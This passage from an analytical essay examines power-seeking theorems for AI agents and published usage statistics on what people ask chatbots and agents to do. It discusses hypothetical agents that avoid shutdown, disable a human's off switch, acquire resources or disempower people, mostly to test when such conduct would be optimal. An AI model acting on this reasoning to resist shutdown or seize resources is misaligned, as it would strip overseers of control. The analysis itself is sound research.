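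The objection is strongest where an informed source, such as the user, chooses the goal. A user who wants an email translated will not ask for it to be displayed backwards on a hundred screens. The objection is weaker where the agent might end up with a different goal from the one the user intended. Turner once suggested that reshuffling outcomes is often, though not always, a reasonable model of how someone might misspecify a reward. Thorstad expects the errors of capable systems to be much less arbitrary. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a long task, but it fits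 his narrower claim that a capable language model is unlikely to misread a request in a way that resembles a random rearrangement of outcomes.

Defining goals by features also gives the theorems' defenders an answer to Dreamland, the network of harmless states that Thorstad puts in place of shutdown. If a goal depends only on which document is finished, all of Dreamland counts as one outcome, however large it is, while the report and the spreadsheet still count separately. Most versions of a goal then favour staying on, but this result depends on an assumption about what users care about. That supports Thorstad's broader conclusion that these arguments need more substantive premises about the agents.

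He also argues that the theorems don't show that an agent would try to disempower people. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying, but an agent might want to stay on for another reason, such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

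### Goals that training leaves open

To answer the complaint about luck, a defender has to explain how an agent could come to have a reshuffled goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives the best explanation so far. Training constrains an agent's goal only in the situations that training covers. Many goals lead to the same behavior in those situations but different behavior elsewhere, and the agent might have learned any of them.

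Their illustration is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so rewarding the agent for reaching the coin or for reaching the end would have produced the same behaviour. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramár define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They argue that reshuffling rewards among states the agent never visited in training changes nothing it experienced, so every reshuffled version is still compatible with training. This set of plausible goals therefore meets the closure condition that ordinary requests fail to meet.

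Suppose the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, where it can either shut down and collect the reward for doing so once, or move to one of ten other unfamiliar states and stay there. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying in a state forever is worth ten times its reward. A goal that assigns 1 to shutdown and 0.05 to each of the other states favours shutting down, which is worth 1, over staying in any of those states, which is worth 0.5. If we swap the 1 with any of the ten 0.05s, staying in that state is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0.05. Every goal that favours shutdown has at least ten compatible versions that don't, so at least ten elevenths of the versions avoid shutdown. With n unfamiliar states that the agent can keep revisiting, and a discount rate high enough for the rewards from those visits to add up, the share of versions that avoid shutdown is at least n/(n + 1).

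This setup favours shutdown less than the office example did, because shutdown gives its reward only once, whereas *off* gave its reward at every step. To be the best choice here, shutdown must have a reward at least ten times that of any other state. The theorem also requires that no reward be negative. Suppose instead that every step of continued operation uses up money or the user's time, so that the rewards are −3 for shutdown and −1 for each of the ten other states. Shutting down then totals −3 and staying on totals −10. If we swap shutdown's reward with that of any other state, shutting down totals −1 and the best way of staying on still totals −10. All the versions favour shutdown, so the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

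Krakovna and Kramár list these conditions, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal and that the world has finitely many states and actions. Their strongest assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. The theorem counts versions, so n/(n + 1) is a probability only under this assumption. A uniform draw gives a simple rule that carries over from training the same chance as a jumble of unrelated rewards for new states, and the jumbles vastly outnumber the rules.

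CoinRun fits poorly with such a draw. An agent with a random goal for unfamiliar levels could have headed almost anywhere, but the actual agent headed for the end of the level, a feature that had gone together with reward in training. This was the wrong feature, which is worrying, but the behavior shows that training selected among features rather than among arbitrary assignments of reward. An agent facing an unfamiliar kind of shutdown might likewise carry over what it had learned, whether that was to stop when told or to finish the task whatever happened. We can't infer which is more likely from the number of unfamiliar states. If training made a goal that accepts shutdown 100 times as likely as each of its ten reshuffled versions, k would be 0.1, and the guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown would fall from 10/11 to 1/11.

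The theorem also assumes that the agent can't get from the new state to any state it has visited before. We can partly relax this assumption. If some of the reachable states are familiar, training has already constrained their rewards, but we can still swap the reward for shutdown with those of the unfamiliar states, and n becomes smaller. The argument does require shutdown itself to be unfamiliar. If training has already settled how the agent values being switched off, a swap would contradict that training, so we can't use swaps to count compatible versions.

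Reshuffling the rewards of unvisited states leaves the agent's training behaviour optimal only if the agent couldn't have reached those states during training. If it could have reached one, a reshuffling that gave that state a very high reward would have given the agent a reason to abandon its task and go there. The agent didn't, so that reshuffling is incompatible with its behaviour. The more chances to take extra resources an agent has passed up in training, the fewer goals that assign high reward to those resources remain in the set of compatible goals.

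When a user asks for an email to be translated, the assistant is usually in a situation much like ones it has met before, with a familiar way to finish and stop. The theorem's conditions are harder to meet there than when a request puts an agent in a new situation, with tools, permissions or sums of money unlike any in its training. Krakovna and Kramár's argument therefore applies less to most ordinary requests than to unusual ones, and even for those its probability depends on a uniform draw that nobody has shown to be realistic.

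## What do people ask AI systems to do?

People mostly ask AI systems for advice, information and help with writing. The companies that run the systems publish counts of these requests, which are the closest available approximation to a measured request distribution. The counts describe common requests in detail but provide little information about the rare, very large ones, on which the reply to the critics depends.

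### Messages to chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks use of the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The study sampled 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news report on it.

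GPT-5 classified the messages, and no researcher read them, co-author David Deming explains on his blog, forklightning. Because a single message is often unclear on its own, the model also received the ten messages before it. It assigned each message to one of 24 topics and judged whether the message was related to work and what the user wanted. The team checked the model's labels against human judgements of messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

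Nearly 80% of the messages fell into three groups. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and workout plans, made up 28.3%, writing 28.1%, and seeking information 21.3%. Computer programming made up 4.2%. Across all groups, 73% of messages were unrelated to work.

Requests to edit or criticise a supplied text made up 10.6% of all messages and translation another 4.5%, so together they account for over half of the writing requests. UNU reports that two thirds of writing requests only modify the user's text. Translating an email is the stock example of an ordinary request, and translation requests are very common, at over 110 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

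The study also divided messages by intent. In "asking" messages, the user wants information or advice. In "doing" messages, the user wants output, such as a draft or some code, and in "expressing" messages, the user wants neither. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the shares as 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Deming reports that asking and doing had equal shares in mid-2024, and that asking had risen to 52% a year later.

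Asking is the hardest of these categories to fit into the power-seeking argument, which concerns agents that act. If someone asks a chatbot how to start a business, the answer may be very useful to them, but the chatbot's task ends once it has answered, and the person carries out the plan.

### The move towards agents

Consumer chat looks much the same in 2026. ChatGPT now has more than a billion users, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists practical guidance, writing and information as the leading uses. Images and other media are the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. At work, people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to do a task as they are outside work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that after six months users had tried twice as many kinds of task and were sending 50% more messages a day.

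Anthropic's chatbot Claude attracts more technical users, but its conversations are fairly similar. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts them by their main output. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%, while code and technical work made up about a sixth. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes an earlier count that put coding at 35% in February 2026. That count used a different classification and included traffic from developers' own software, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. It also found that use was becoming more varied, as the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic on Claude's website and apps in three months.

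The larger change is that some users now hand whole jobs to agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. They typically ask it to fix, build or check something, and only sometimes ask for advice. Of the people active on ChatGPT or Codex, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of those in organisations. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it.

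Businesses use agents and chatbots for different work. In a sample of over 10 million business messages, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* found that writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT, while nearly 75% of messages to agents concerned coding or operating software systems and other agents. The number of legal staff using Codex each week had grown to 108 times its February level, compared with 5 times for engineers, though legal staff presumably started from a very low base.

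Agents also do a lot of routine office work. Anthropic analysed 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 of Cowork, its agent for such work. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reports that about half were business operations or text-based work, and that typical jobs were preparing reports, checklists and presentations. An agent with access to a computer could do much more than these jobs require, but users often don't ask it to.

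People are also using programming agents more for office work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while data analysis and document writing roughly doubled to 20%. Operating software, which includes deploying programs and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. This increase matters most for the argument about power, because an agent that runs live systems needs permissions that an agent editing a file does not.

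The average value of the jobs also rose by 27% over the period, based on Anthropic's estimates of what each would cost on a freelance marketplace. Anthropic describes these estimates as coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.

### How long and how costly requests are

The clearest figures on how long AI agents work at a time come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, about 60 times the median.

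That is a wide gap. If a turn had the same chance of ending in every second, however long it had already run, the 99.9th percentile would be only about ten times the median. The longest turns don't necessarily make up most of the agent's running time, though. In a thousand turns, one that lasts 45 minutes takes as long as 60 median turns, while the longest 500 together take at least as long as 500 median turns. The rarest turns could make up most of the total only if some of them ran for many hours, and the published percentiles don't show whether any did.

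The trend is also less steady than those two dates suggest. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was because the user base doubled, which brought in a wider mix of work, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined jobs. The median barely changed. Most people asked for short pieces of work throughout, and the growth came from a small group with the longest turns.

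In the later Claude Code study, each prompt led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes to over a hundred. Experts in the subject got about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output per prompt, while novices got 5 actions and 600 words. Even among people who want the same kind of thing, then, the amount of work per prompt depends partly on how well they can direct an agent.

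Requests also differ in how much computing they take. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and more tokens take more computing. Among work conversations with Claude in chat and Cowork, those that built an app used over three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Building an app therefore used more than 15 times as many tokens as an explanation.

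Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how many hours an experienced person would need to do the work that users requested from Codex. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start of 2026 and June. This is the best evidence that ambitious use is spreading, though it measures the share of users, not the share of requests. A user who made one such request and asked for two hundred small repairs counts the same as a user who made only such long requests.

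Use is also very uneven across people. Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens that individual users got from ChatGPT and Codex combined, although fewer than 1% of those people used it. On average, Codex users got at least 20 times as many tokens from Codex as everyone else got from ChatGPT.

Usage is even more concentrated for LobsterAI, a Chinese office agent made by NetEase Youdao. 凤凰网's *中国办公Agent用户报告* (2026) summarises the company's figures, which cover more than a million users since February 2026. The top 5% of users accounted for 53.5% of the computing power used, and the top 20% for 87.4%. An average user in the top 5% therefore used about 68 times as much as an average user in the bottom 80%. The average size of a single task had also been doubling every three months.

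These totals have a heavy tail, meaning that a few users account for much of the whole. They don't show whether a heavy user sent one enormous job or a thousand small ones, and business data suggest that both happen. In OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals*, workers at the heaviest-using firms consumed 3.5 times as much AI output as workers at typical firms. Most of the difference came from more use per message, and the number of messages explained only 36% of it. By June 2026 the gap, in output tokens per active user, had grown to 8.3 times.

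### Very large and open-ended jobs

Some single jobs are far larger than anything these percentiles cover. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how Claude rewrote Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the rewrite took Claude 11 days with one engineer supervising.

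A job like that uses a lot of computing power, and more would probably have finished it sooner. But the job is done once the new program does what the old one did, and further resources add little after that. In this respect the port is more like the translated email than a request to cure cancer as quickly as possible.

A request to make money has no natural end, because any profit leaves room for a larger one. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy grouped nearly a million tool calls (actions that agents take through other software) from customers using its programming interface. One group, labeled "Autonomously execute cryptocurrency trades for profit generation", averaged 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest scores, but only 2.2 for risk. Because this goal is open-ended and a trader with more capital can usually make more, the group is about as close as the published data come to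 the goals in the power-seeking literature.

Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades in this example were real or simulated, and it didn't publish how common they were. If they were real, the user may have limited how much the agent could spend. Anthropic found a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, on 80% of tool calls, but it expects that figure to be too high because the classifier tended to overestimate human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible.

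Weekends, when people have time for their own projects, also bring some of the largest increases in the use of Claude Code for trading with quantitative models, and conversations about starting a business peak then too. Most of these users presumably want help with a particular program or plan. But a request can be open-ended without being long. A user might type an instruction to keep trading profitably in less than a minute, and an agent might need only a few seconds for each trade.

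### Gaps in the logs

Usage studies classify requests by topic and output, which doesn't show how much extra resources would help with a request. For example, "computer programming" covers both fixing a missing bracket and porting the JavaScript runtime Bun. These studies therefore can't separate ordinary requests from ambitious ones.

Token counts are a better guide to the size of a task than its topic is, but they measure how many tokens the agent used, not what it would have achieved with more. They are also a poor guide to value, since a short answer about a drug interaction can matter more than a long program that nobody runs. Anthropic found that conversations about higher-paid work generally used more tokens, with some large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.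 Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026) also distinguishes output tokens from completed work and economic value.

The request distribution also depends on what is counted. When people write a blog post with Claude in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. Counting messages therefore gives a typical chat or Cowork post 13 times the weight of a typical Claude Code post, even though the agent did more of the work in Claude Code.

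Counting tool calls gives long jobs more weight than counting requests does. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 small requests with one tool call each, and one large job with 10,000. The large job makes up about 0.1% of requests but 91% of tool calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample of tool calls overrepresents long jobs for this reason. Both counts are correct, so a critic of the power-seeking conclusions who cites messages and a defender who cites tool calls may be describing the same users.

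Each product also has its own users. The table compares the share of programming in five of them.

| Product | Unit counted | Period | Share of programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Messages | To mid-2025 | 4.2% |
| Claude in chat and Cowork | Conversations | Spring 2026 | About one sixth |
| LobsterAI | Tasks | February to September 2026 | 38.5% |
| Claude through the programming interface | Tool calls | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nearly 50% |
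| Claude Code | Sessions | October 2025 to April 2026 | About 56% |

The definitions differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain a range from 4% to 56%. OpenAI says that its consumer figures, *Signals individual data*, which run to September 2026, leave out business accounts and Codex and so probably underrepresent business and technical use. The Claude Code study leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Agents have the most freedom in those sessions, so leaving them out probably makes agents' work look more closely supervised than it is.

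Random samples can easily miss very rare requests. If one message in ten million gave an AI system an open-ended and highly ambitious goal, 2.5 billion messages a day would include 250 such requests. A random sample of 1.58 million messages would have only about a 15% chance of containing at least one.

Larger samples help somewhat. Google's ATLAS study drew on 15 million conversations (Nordqvist 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us*). If one conversation in ten million contained one of these requests, the sample would include one or two on average, and a classifier would probably file them under business advice or programming. Privacy rules can also remove rare requests. Anthropic's autonomy study automatically drops any group of tasks that too few customers share, however large the tasks are.

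## How much do extra resources help with an ordinary request?

Extra resources can't help much with most ordinary requests, because a capable agent would probably succeed without them. An agent with a 98% chance of translating an email correctly can gain at most 2 percentage points, however much money or computing power it obtains. Obtaining resources also takes time and may go wrong. If these drawbacks outweigh a 2-point gain, gathering resources first is a mistake.

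An agent that cared only about the translation would still leave other people's servers alone, because trying to take them over would make a good translation less likely. This objection to power-seeking conclusions therefore doesn't require the agent to be weak or well-meaning.

### Useful to have, costly to get

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for Sia to improve its own reasoning, develop advanced technology or hoard resources, because doing so would only delay the delivery.

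Gallow distinguishes between whether resources would be useful to have and whether it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time to him and he might fail anyway. He warns that people who say an agent "will be incentivised" to get something may show only that it would be useful, then conclude that the agent will pursue it.

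Thorstad refuses to rob a bank because of his other values, which an agent with a single goal would lack. Gallow's point about delay and risk would still apply to such an agent, because both work against its goal.

Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligent agent could get resources so easily that the costs would hardly matter. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. That answer works for an agent with unknown goals, but less well for one carrying out a request. We know that the customer wants the milk soon, so we can measure the cost in minutes, and a more capable agent may be able to rent a data centre faster.

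But a more capable agent would also be less likely to fail with the resources it already has. Suppose greater ability reduces the penalty for the delay from 2 points to 0.2, and the chance of failing with existing resources from 2% to 0.1%. The penalty is still twice the most the agent could gain from extra resources.

Gallow acknowledges that one example can't refute a claim about most goals, so he also asks what Sia would do with random desires. In his model, the value Sia gives each possible course of the world is independent of the others, with the same average and a symmetrical spread. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. When there are more than two options and the values follow a bell curve, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. When its choices unfold over time, it also tends to keep more options open and often to preserve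 its desires. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

In one of his games, Sia is offered a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, each equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia has only a 1 in 10 chance of taking the first. But if the user has asked for the first prize, Sia gains nothing by waiting. Keeping choices open can also be dangerous. In another game, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. With random desires, Sia is much more likely to begin with roulette.

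None of these games includes a resource that would raise Sia's chance of success in later choices, so they provide little evidence about whether gathering resources helps. The milk example is better evidence for the critics, but it depends on knowing the goal.

### Starting now or getting a bigger budget first

Suppose an agent can start work on a request immediately with a small budget, or first acquire a large one. The delay lowers the agent's chance of success by 2 percentage points, whatever the request. The chances of success in the table are invented and don't include this reduction.

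| Request | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Ambitious | 0.05 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary request, acquiring the large budget gives a 0.99 chance of success minus a 0.02 penalty for the delay, or 0.97. Starting at once gives 0.98, so the agent should do that. Even a budget that guaranteed success would only match that 0.98. For the ambitious request, the budget adds far more than the delay subtracts, so acquiring it could be better on average across many requests even if it isn't better for most of them.

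For the critics' argument to work, the gain from extra resources must be smaller than the loss from the delay in acquiring them, not just small. If the delay lowered the chance of success by only half a percentage point, the agent would have a 0.985 chance of fulfilling the ordinary request with the large budget, so it should acquire that budget.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares included the same condition in an early set of power-seeking theorems. Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that their model divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. If the agent doesn't care about the region where people live, it will strip that region of resources whenever they would let it achieve more elsewhere. If it cares about the region up to some limit, it will still do so when the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit.

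Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that anyone who expects an indifferent agent to leave people alone must argue that people's resources wouldn't be worth the effort of acquiring them. This is easy to argue for an agent delivering milk, but much harder for the agent in their illustration, which aims to set as many bits as possible to 1 and can use more energy until it has no bits left to flip.

Real budgets have more than two possible sizes, and each increase usually helps less than the one before. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 2% and halves with each doubling of the budget. The next table shows the chance of success before and after subtracting a fixed penalty for each doubling.

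| Budget compared with the start | Before costs | Each doubling costs 0.4 points | Each doubling costs 0.04 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 times | 99% | 98.6% | 98.96% |
| 4 times | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.42% |
| 8 times | 99.75% | 98.55% | 99.63% |
| 16 times | 99.88% | 98.28% | 99.72% |
| 32 times | 99.94% | 97.94% | 99.74% |
| 64 times | 99.97% | 97.57% | 99.73% |

The agent should stop at four times its original budget if it loses 0.4 points for each doubling, and at 32 times if it loses 0.04. A smaller penalty therefore leads the agent to acquire more, even for an ordinary request. But 32 times the cost of translating an email is still a very small sum. To justify a budget a million times the original, the penalty for each doubling would have to be less than about two millionths of a point. Assuming a fixed penalty also favors acquisition, since the twentieth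 doubling is usually much harder to get than the first.

An agent may also be able to start with the small budget and acquire more only if it fails. If failure is easy to notice and there is time left, this is often the best plan, and under it the agent acquires more in only 2% of cases.

An ordinary request can become a hard one while the agent is working on it. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder may find that the folder is locked. Its chance of success with its existing permissions is then close to zero, and administrator access would help a great deal. A log of what users first typed won't show when this happens.

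### Fetching the coffee

Staying switched on is different from acquiring resources, because a switched-off agent can't finish anything. With the small budget, shutdown before the work is done would lower the chance of success by 98 percentage points for the ordinary request and 5 for the ambitious one. Diminishing returns from extra resources don't weaken the incentive to stay on. Shutdown lowers the chance of success more when the request is easier.

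In a 2019 exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the argument with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He then adds a human who has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

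The AI researcher Yann LeCun replies that the robot's drive to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be very foolish to leave out safeguards. The neuroscientist Tony Zador replies that attacking people is risky for any robot that isn't all-powerful, and that an all-powerful one would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as a force field around the off switch. Russell answers that pressing the button is still optimal in the model as he defined it. He adds that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

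Turner thinks the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given the robot's environment and what we believe about its objective. For a known request, that depends largely on the drawbacks of pressing the button, and Russell assumes there are none. Suppose the chance of interruption is 0.1% and the robot otherwise succeeds 98% of the time. Disabling the human then raises the robot's chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points, a gain that even a small delay or risk of retaliation could outweigh. If the chance of interruption is 30%, the gain is about 29 points, and a short delay no longer makes much difference.

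LeCun's first point limits how long the incentive lasts if the goal is complete when the coffee arrives. Not all reward functions work this way. The office assistant earns a reward for every step it spends with the finished report on the screen, so it would lose reward by shutting down at any time. Most users would be just as happy with the report if the assistant switched itself off afterwards. A reward function that reflected this would give the assistant no reason to resist shutdown once the work was done.

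Under the coffee argument, the robot therefore has reason to keep running until it finishes the task, and to interfere somewhat with people who might stop it. It has reason to acquire resources on a large scale only if it needs them to keep people away from its off switch. That is implausible for a short errand, because securing the switch against everyone would take much longer than fetching the coffee.

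The person who presses the switch may also be the one who asked for the coffee. If so, they have probably changed their mind, and a goal that allowed for this wouldn't count the interruption as a failure. Russell similarly proposes leaving machines uncertain about their objectives, so that they avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who summed up the exchange, thought the disagreement depended on whether designers can make the objectives they state match the ones they intend. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of this, while Russell was not.

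### Checking one more time

A robot that can't be certain it has delivered the coffee might not stop when LeCun expects. Bostrom's agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips has this problem, since another check always makes success slightly more probable. This argument goes further than Russell's, because better checks could use more sensors, more computers and eventually as much matter as the agent can get. Bostrom calls this runaway construction "infrastructure profusion", and a summary published by the IEET, a technology ethics think tank, lists it among his categories of malignant failure.

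The gains from extra resources quickly become tiny. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has made a mistake, and that each check misses a mistake one time in ten, independently of the others. After five clean checks, the chance that a mistake remains is about two in ten million. If the finished job is worth $20 to the user, a sixth check is worth at most 0.0004 cents. An agent that gave even slight weight to the cost of its resources would stop after a handful of checks. If all the checks share a flaw, such as a misreading of the request, repeating them helps even less, though a different kind of check might still be worthwhile.

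Bostrom's argument therefore requires either a goal that gives no weight to what the agent gives up to get resources, or resources it can get without giving anything up. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that raises the probability of success promotes the goal, then the sixth check promotes it. But it doesn't follow that an agent with any other use for its time would carry out that check.

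A firm deadline can end the checking even when gathering resources has no downside. If the milk must arrive by six o'clock to count, nothing the agent does after six can change whether it succeeded, so greater certainty has no value. "As soon as possible" is a weaker condition. It discourages the agent from gathering resources before the delivery, since that would delay the milk, as in Gallow's example. After the delivery, however, an agent that is 99.99% sure of success might still go back to check, because late milk is better than none. Bostrom's argument is most troubling at this point, when the task appears to be finished and the agent has nothing else to do.

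A limit on effort, such as "check twice and then stop", works if it is part of the goal. A limit on spending alone is less reliable, because it doesn't cover resources the agent can take without paying.

An ordinary request can need much weaker safeguards than an ambitious one. Thorstad suggests multiplying the value of each action by the probability that people would judge it morally non-catastrophic. Suppose that nobody would object to starting at once and that getting the large budget takes no time. For the ordinary request, the agent would acquire the budget only if the probability that people would judge doing so non-catastrophic was above about 99%, since 0.98/0.99 is about 0.99. For the ambitious request, the probability would only have to be above about 8%.

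Weighing harm directly has a similar effect. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for an agent that values a goal so highly that achievable progress on it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. The ordinary request offers only one percentage point of progress, so the agent would not disempower people if it put the harm at more than a hundredth of the value of finishing the job. It would go ahead only if it ignored the harm or misjudged it very badly.

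### Settling for good enough

A designer could also try to prevent endless checking by building a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 95% chance of success. Turner argues that satisficers can still tend towards power. He models a satisficer as choosing at random among the plans whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Under this model, counting reshuffled versions of a goal gives the same tendency to stay on as it does for optimal agents, but the count is just as uninformative once we know what the user asked for.

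An agent that knows its request may still acquire resources it doesn't need if it accepts any plan that is good enough. In the budget example, the ordinary request has a 98% chance of success if the agent starts at once and 97% if it first acquires the large budget. An agent that maximises its chance of success starts at once, but a satisficer with a 95% threshold accepts either plan. If there is one way to carry out the request with the small budget and nine ways with the large one, a satisficer that chooses at random among the ten acquires the large budget 90% of the time. This is more likely to happen with easy requests, because even wasteful plans meet the threshold.

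A plan's drawbacks affect this agent only if they push the plan below the threshold. A threshold of 97.5% would rule out the large budget here, but a designer would have to know the chances of success quite precisely to set it. A tight deadline is more robust because plans with long preparations fail outright.

The 90% figure also depends on how we count plans. If the nine plans differ only in which server does the translation, we could count them as one, and the chance of acquiring the large budget falls to 50%. The assumption of random choice matters even more. A satisficer that took whichever adequate plan needed the fewest resources would start translating at once without acquiring the large budget. So would one that considered familiar methods first and took the first adequate plan it found.

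Turner distinguishes choosing outcomes at random from choosing actions at random. A Pac-Man that moves at random soon gets eaten, but one that picks a random final outcome and competently pursues it will usually have to survive the first level, because most outcomes come after it. He also notes that systems trained to imitate people favour the kinds of behaviour in their training data, which makes them less likely to choose extreme plans just because there are many of them.

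The argument that a satisficer will try to keep running is therefore stronger than the argument that it will acquire resources on a large scale. Every plan that completes the request requires the agent to run until the work is done, but only some plans require more resources. If a user asks for a translation within a minute, using only the tools already available, plans that require more resources are unacceptable, so even an agent that chooses at random among acceptable plans won't pick them.

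## Can a few ambitious requests decide the average?

A few ambitious requests can decide the average if they gain far more from extra resources than the other requests lose. The critics can then be right that most requests don't benefit from extra resources, even though the average benefit across the same users is positive, which supports the reply to them.

### How a minority can outweigh a majority

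Turner and colleagues prove in Proposition B.1 that one action can lead to more POWER than another and still be less likely to be optimal. In their detour example, the position with three places to settle has more POWER than the one with two (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is the better choice for only a third of goals.

The whole gap in POWER comes from that third of goals. If we sort three independent uniform draws from lowest to highest, their average values are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. When the extra place is the best of the three, an agent without access to it has to take the second best, which lowers its reward by an average of 1/4 per step. Since this happens for a third of goals, the average loss over all goals is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. For the remaining goals, the detour loses only one step of reward. That step is about 1 − γ of the total, so the loss approaches zero as the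 agent becomes more patient.

A minority much smaller than a third can decide the average in the same way. With γ at 0.99, a one-step delay reduces a goal's value by at most about 0.01 on the POWER scale. Goals that gain 0.25 would outweigh such losses if they made up more than about 4% of the total. With γ at 0.9999, about 0.04% would be enough.

Every goal in this example assigns rewards between 0 and 1, so none matters more than another. The minority outweighs the majority in the average because its gain lasts much longer than the majority's loss. Most user requests don't have a long future that would make a delay small by comparison. Someone who needs a translation in the next ten minutes may get no use from it after that, so a delay can noticeably reduce its value.

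### The average in the budget example

In the budget example, after the 2-point penalty for the delay, acquiring the large budget lowers the ordinary request's chance of success by 0.01 and raises the ambitious one's by 0.53. Suppose the agent has to follow one policy for all its requests, and a share ε of them are ambitious. Acquiring the budget is better on average if

0.53 × ε > 0.01 × (1 − ε)

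This holds once ε exceeds 0.01/0.54, or about 1.85%, which is one request in 54.

With a stakes weight of 100, success on an ambitious request counts 100 times as much as success on an ordinary one. The left side of the condition becomes 53 × ε, so an ambitious share of about 0.019%, or one request in about 5,300, is enough.

If one request in a thousand is ambitious, the two weightings lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows the gains and losses from acquiring the budget, summed over a thousand requests.

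| | Equal stakes weights | Ambitious request counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the 1 ambitious request | 0.53 | 53 |
| Loss on the 999 ordinary requests | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Net effect | −9.46 | +43.01 |
| Share of requests better served by the small budget | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The net effect changes sign at a stakes weight of about 19. The usage logs would be the same whether the weight was above or below that figure, because they record only the number of requests of each kind.

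Weighting the count and weighting the average give different results. With a stakes weight of 100, the single ambitious request has about 9% of the total weight, so a weighted count still favours the small budget by ten to one. The weighted average favours the large budget because the ambitious request also gains 53 times as much as an ordinary request loses.

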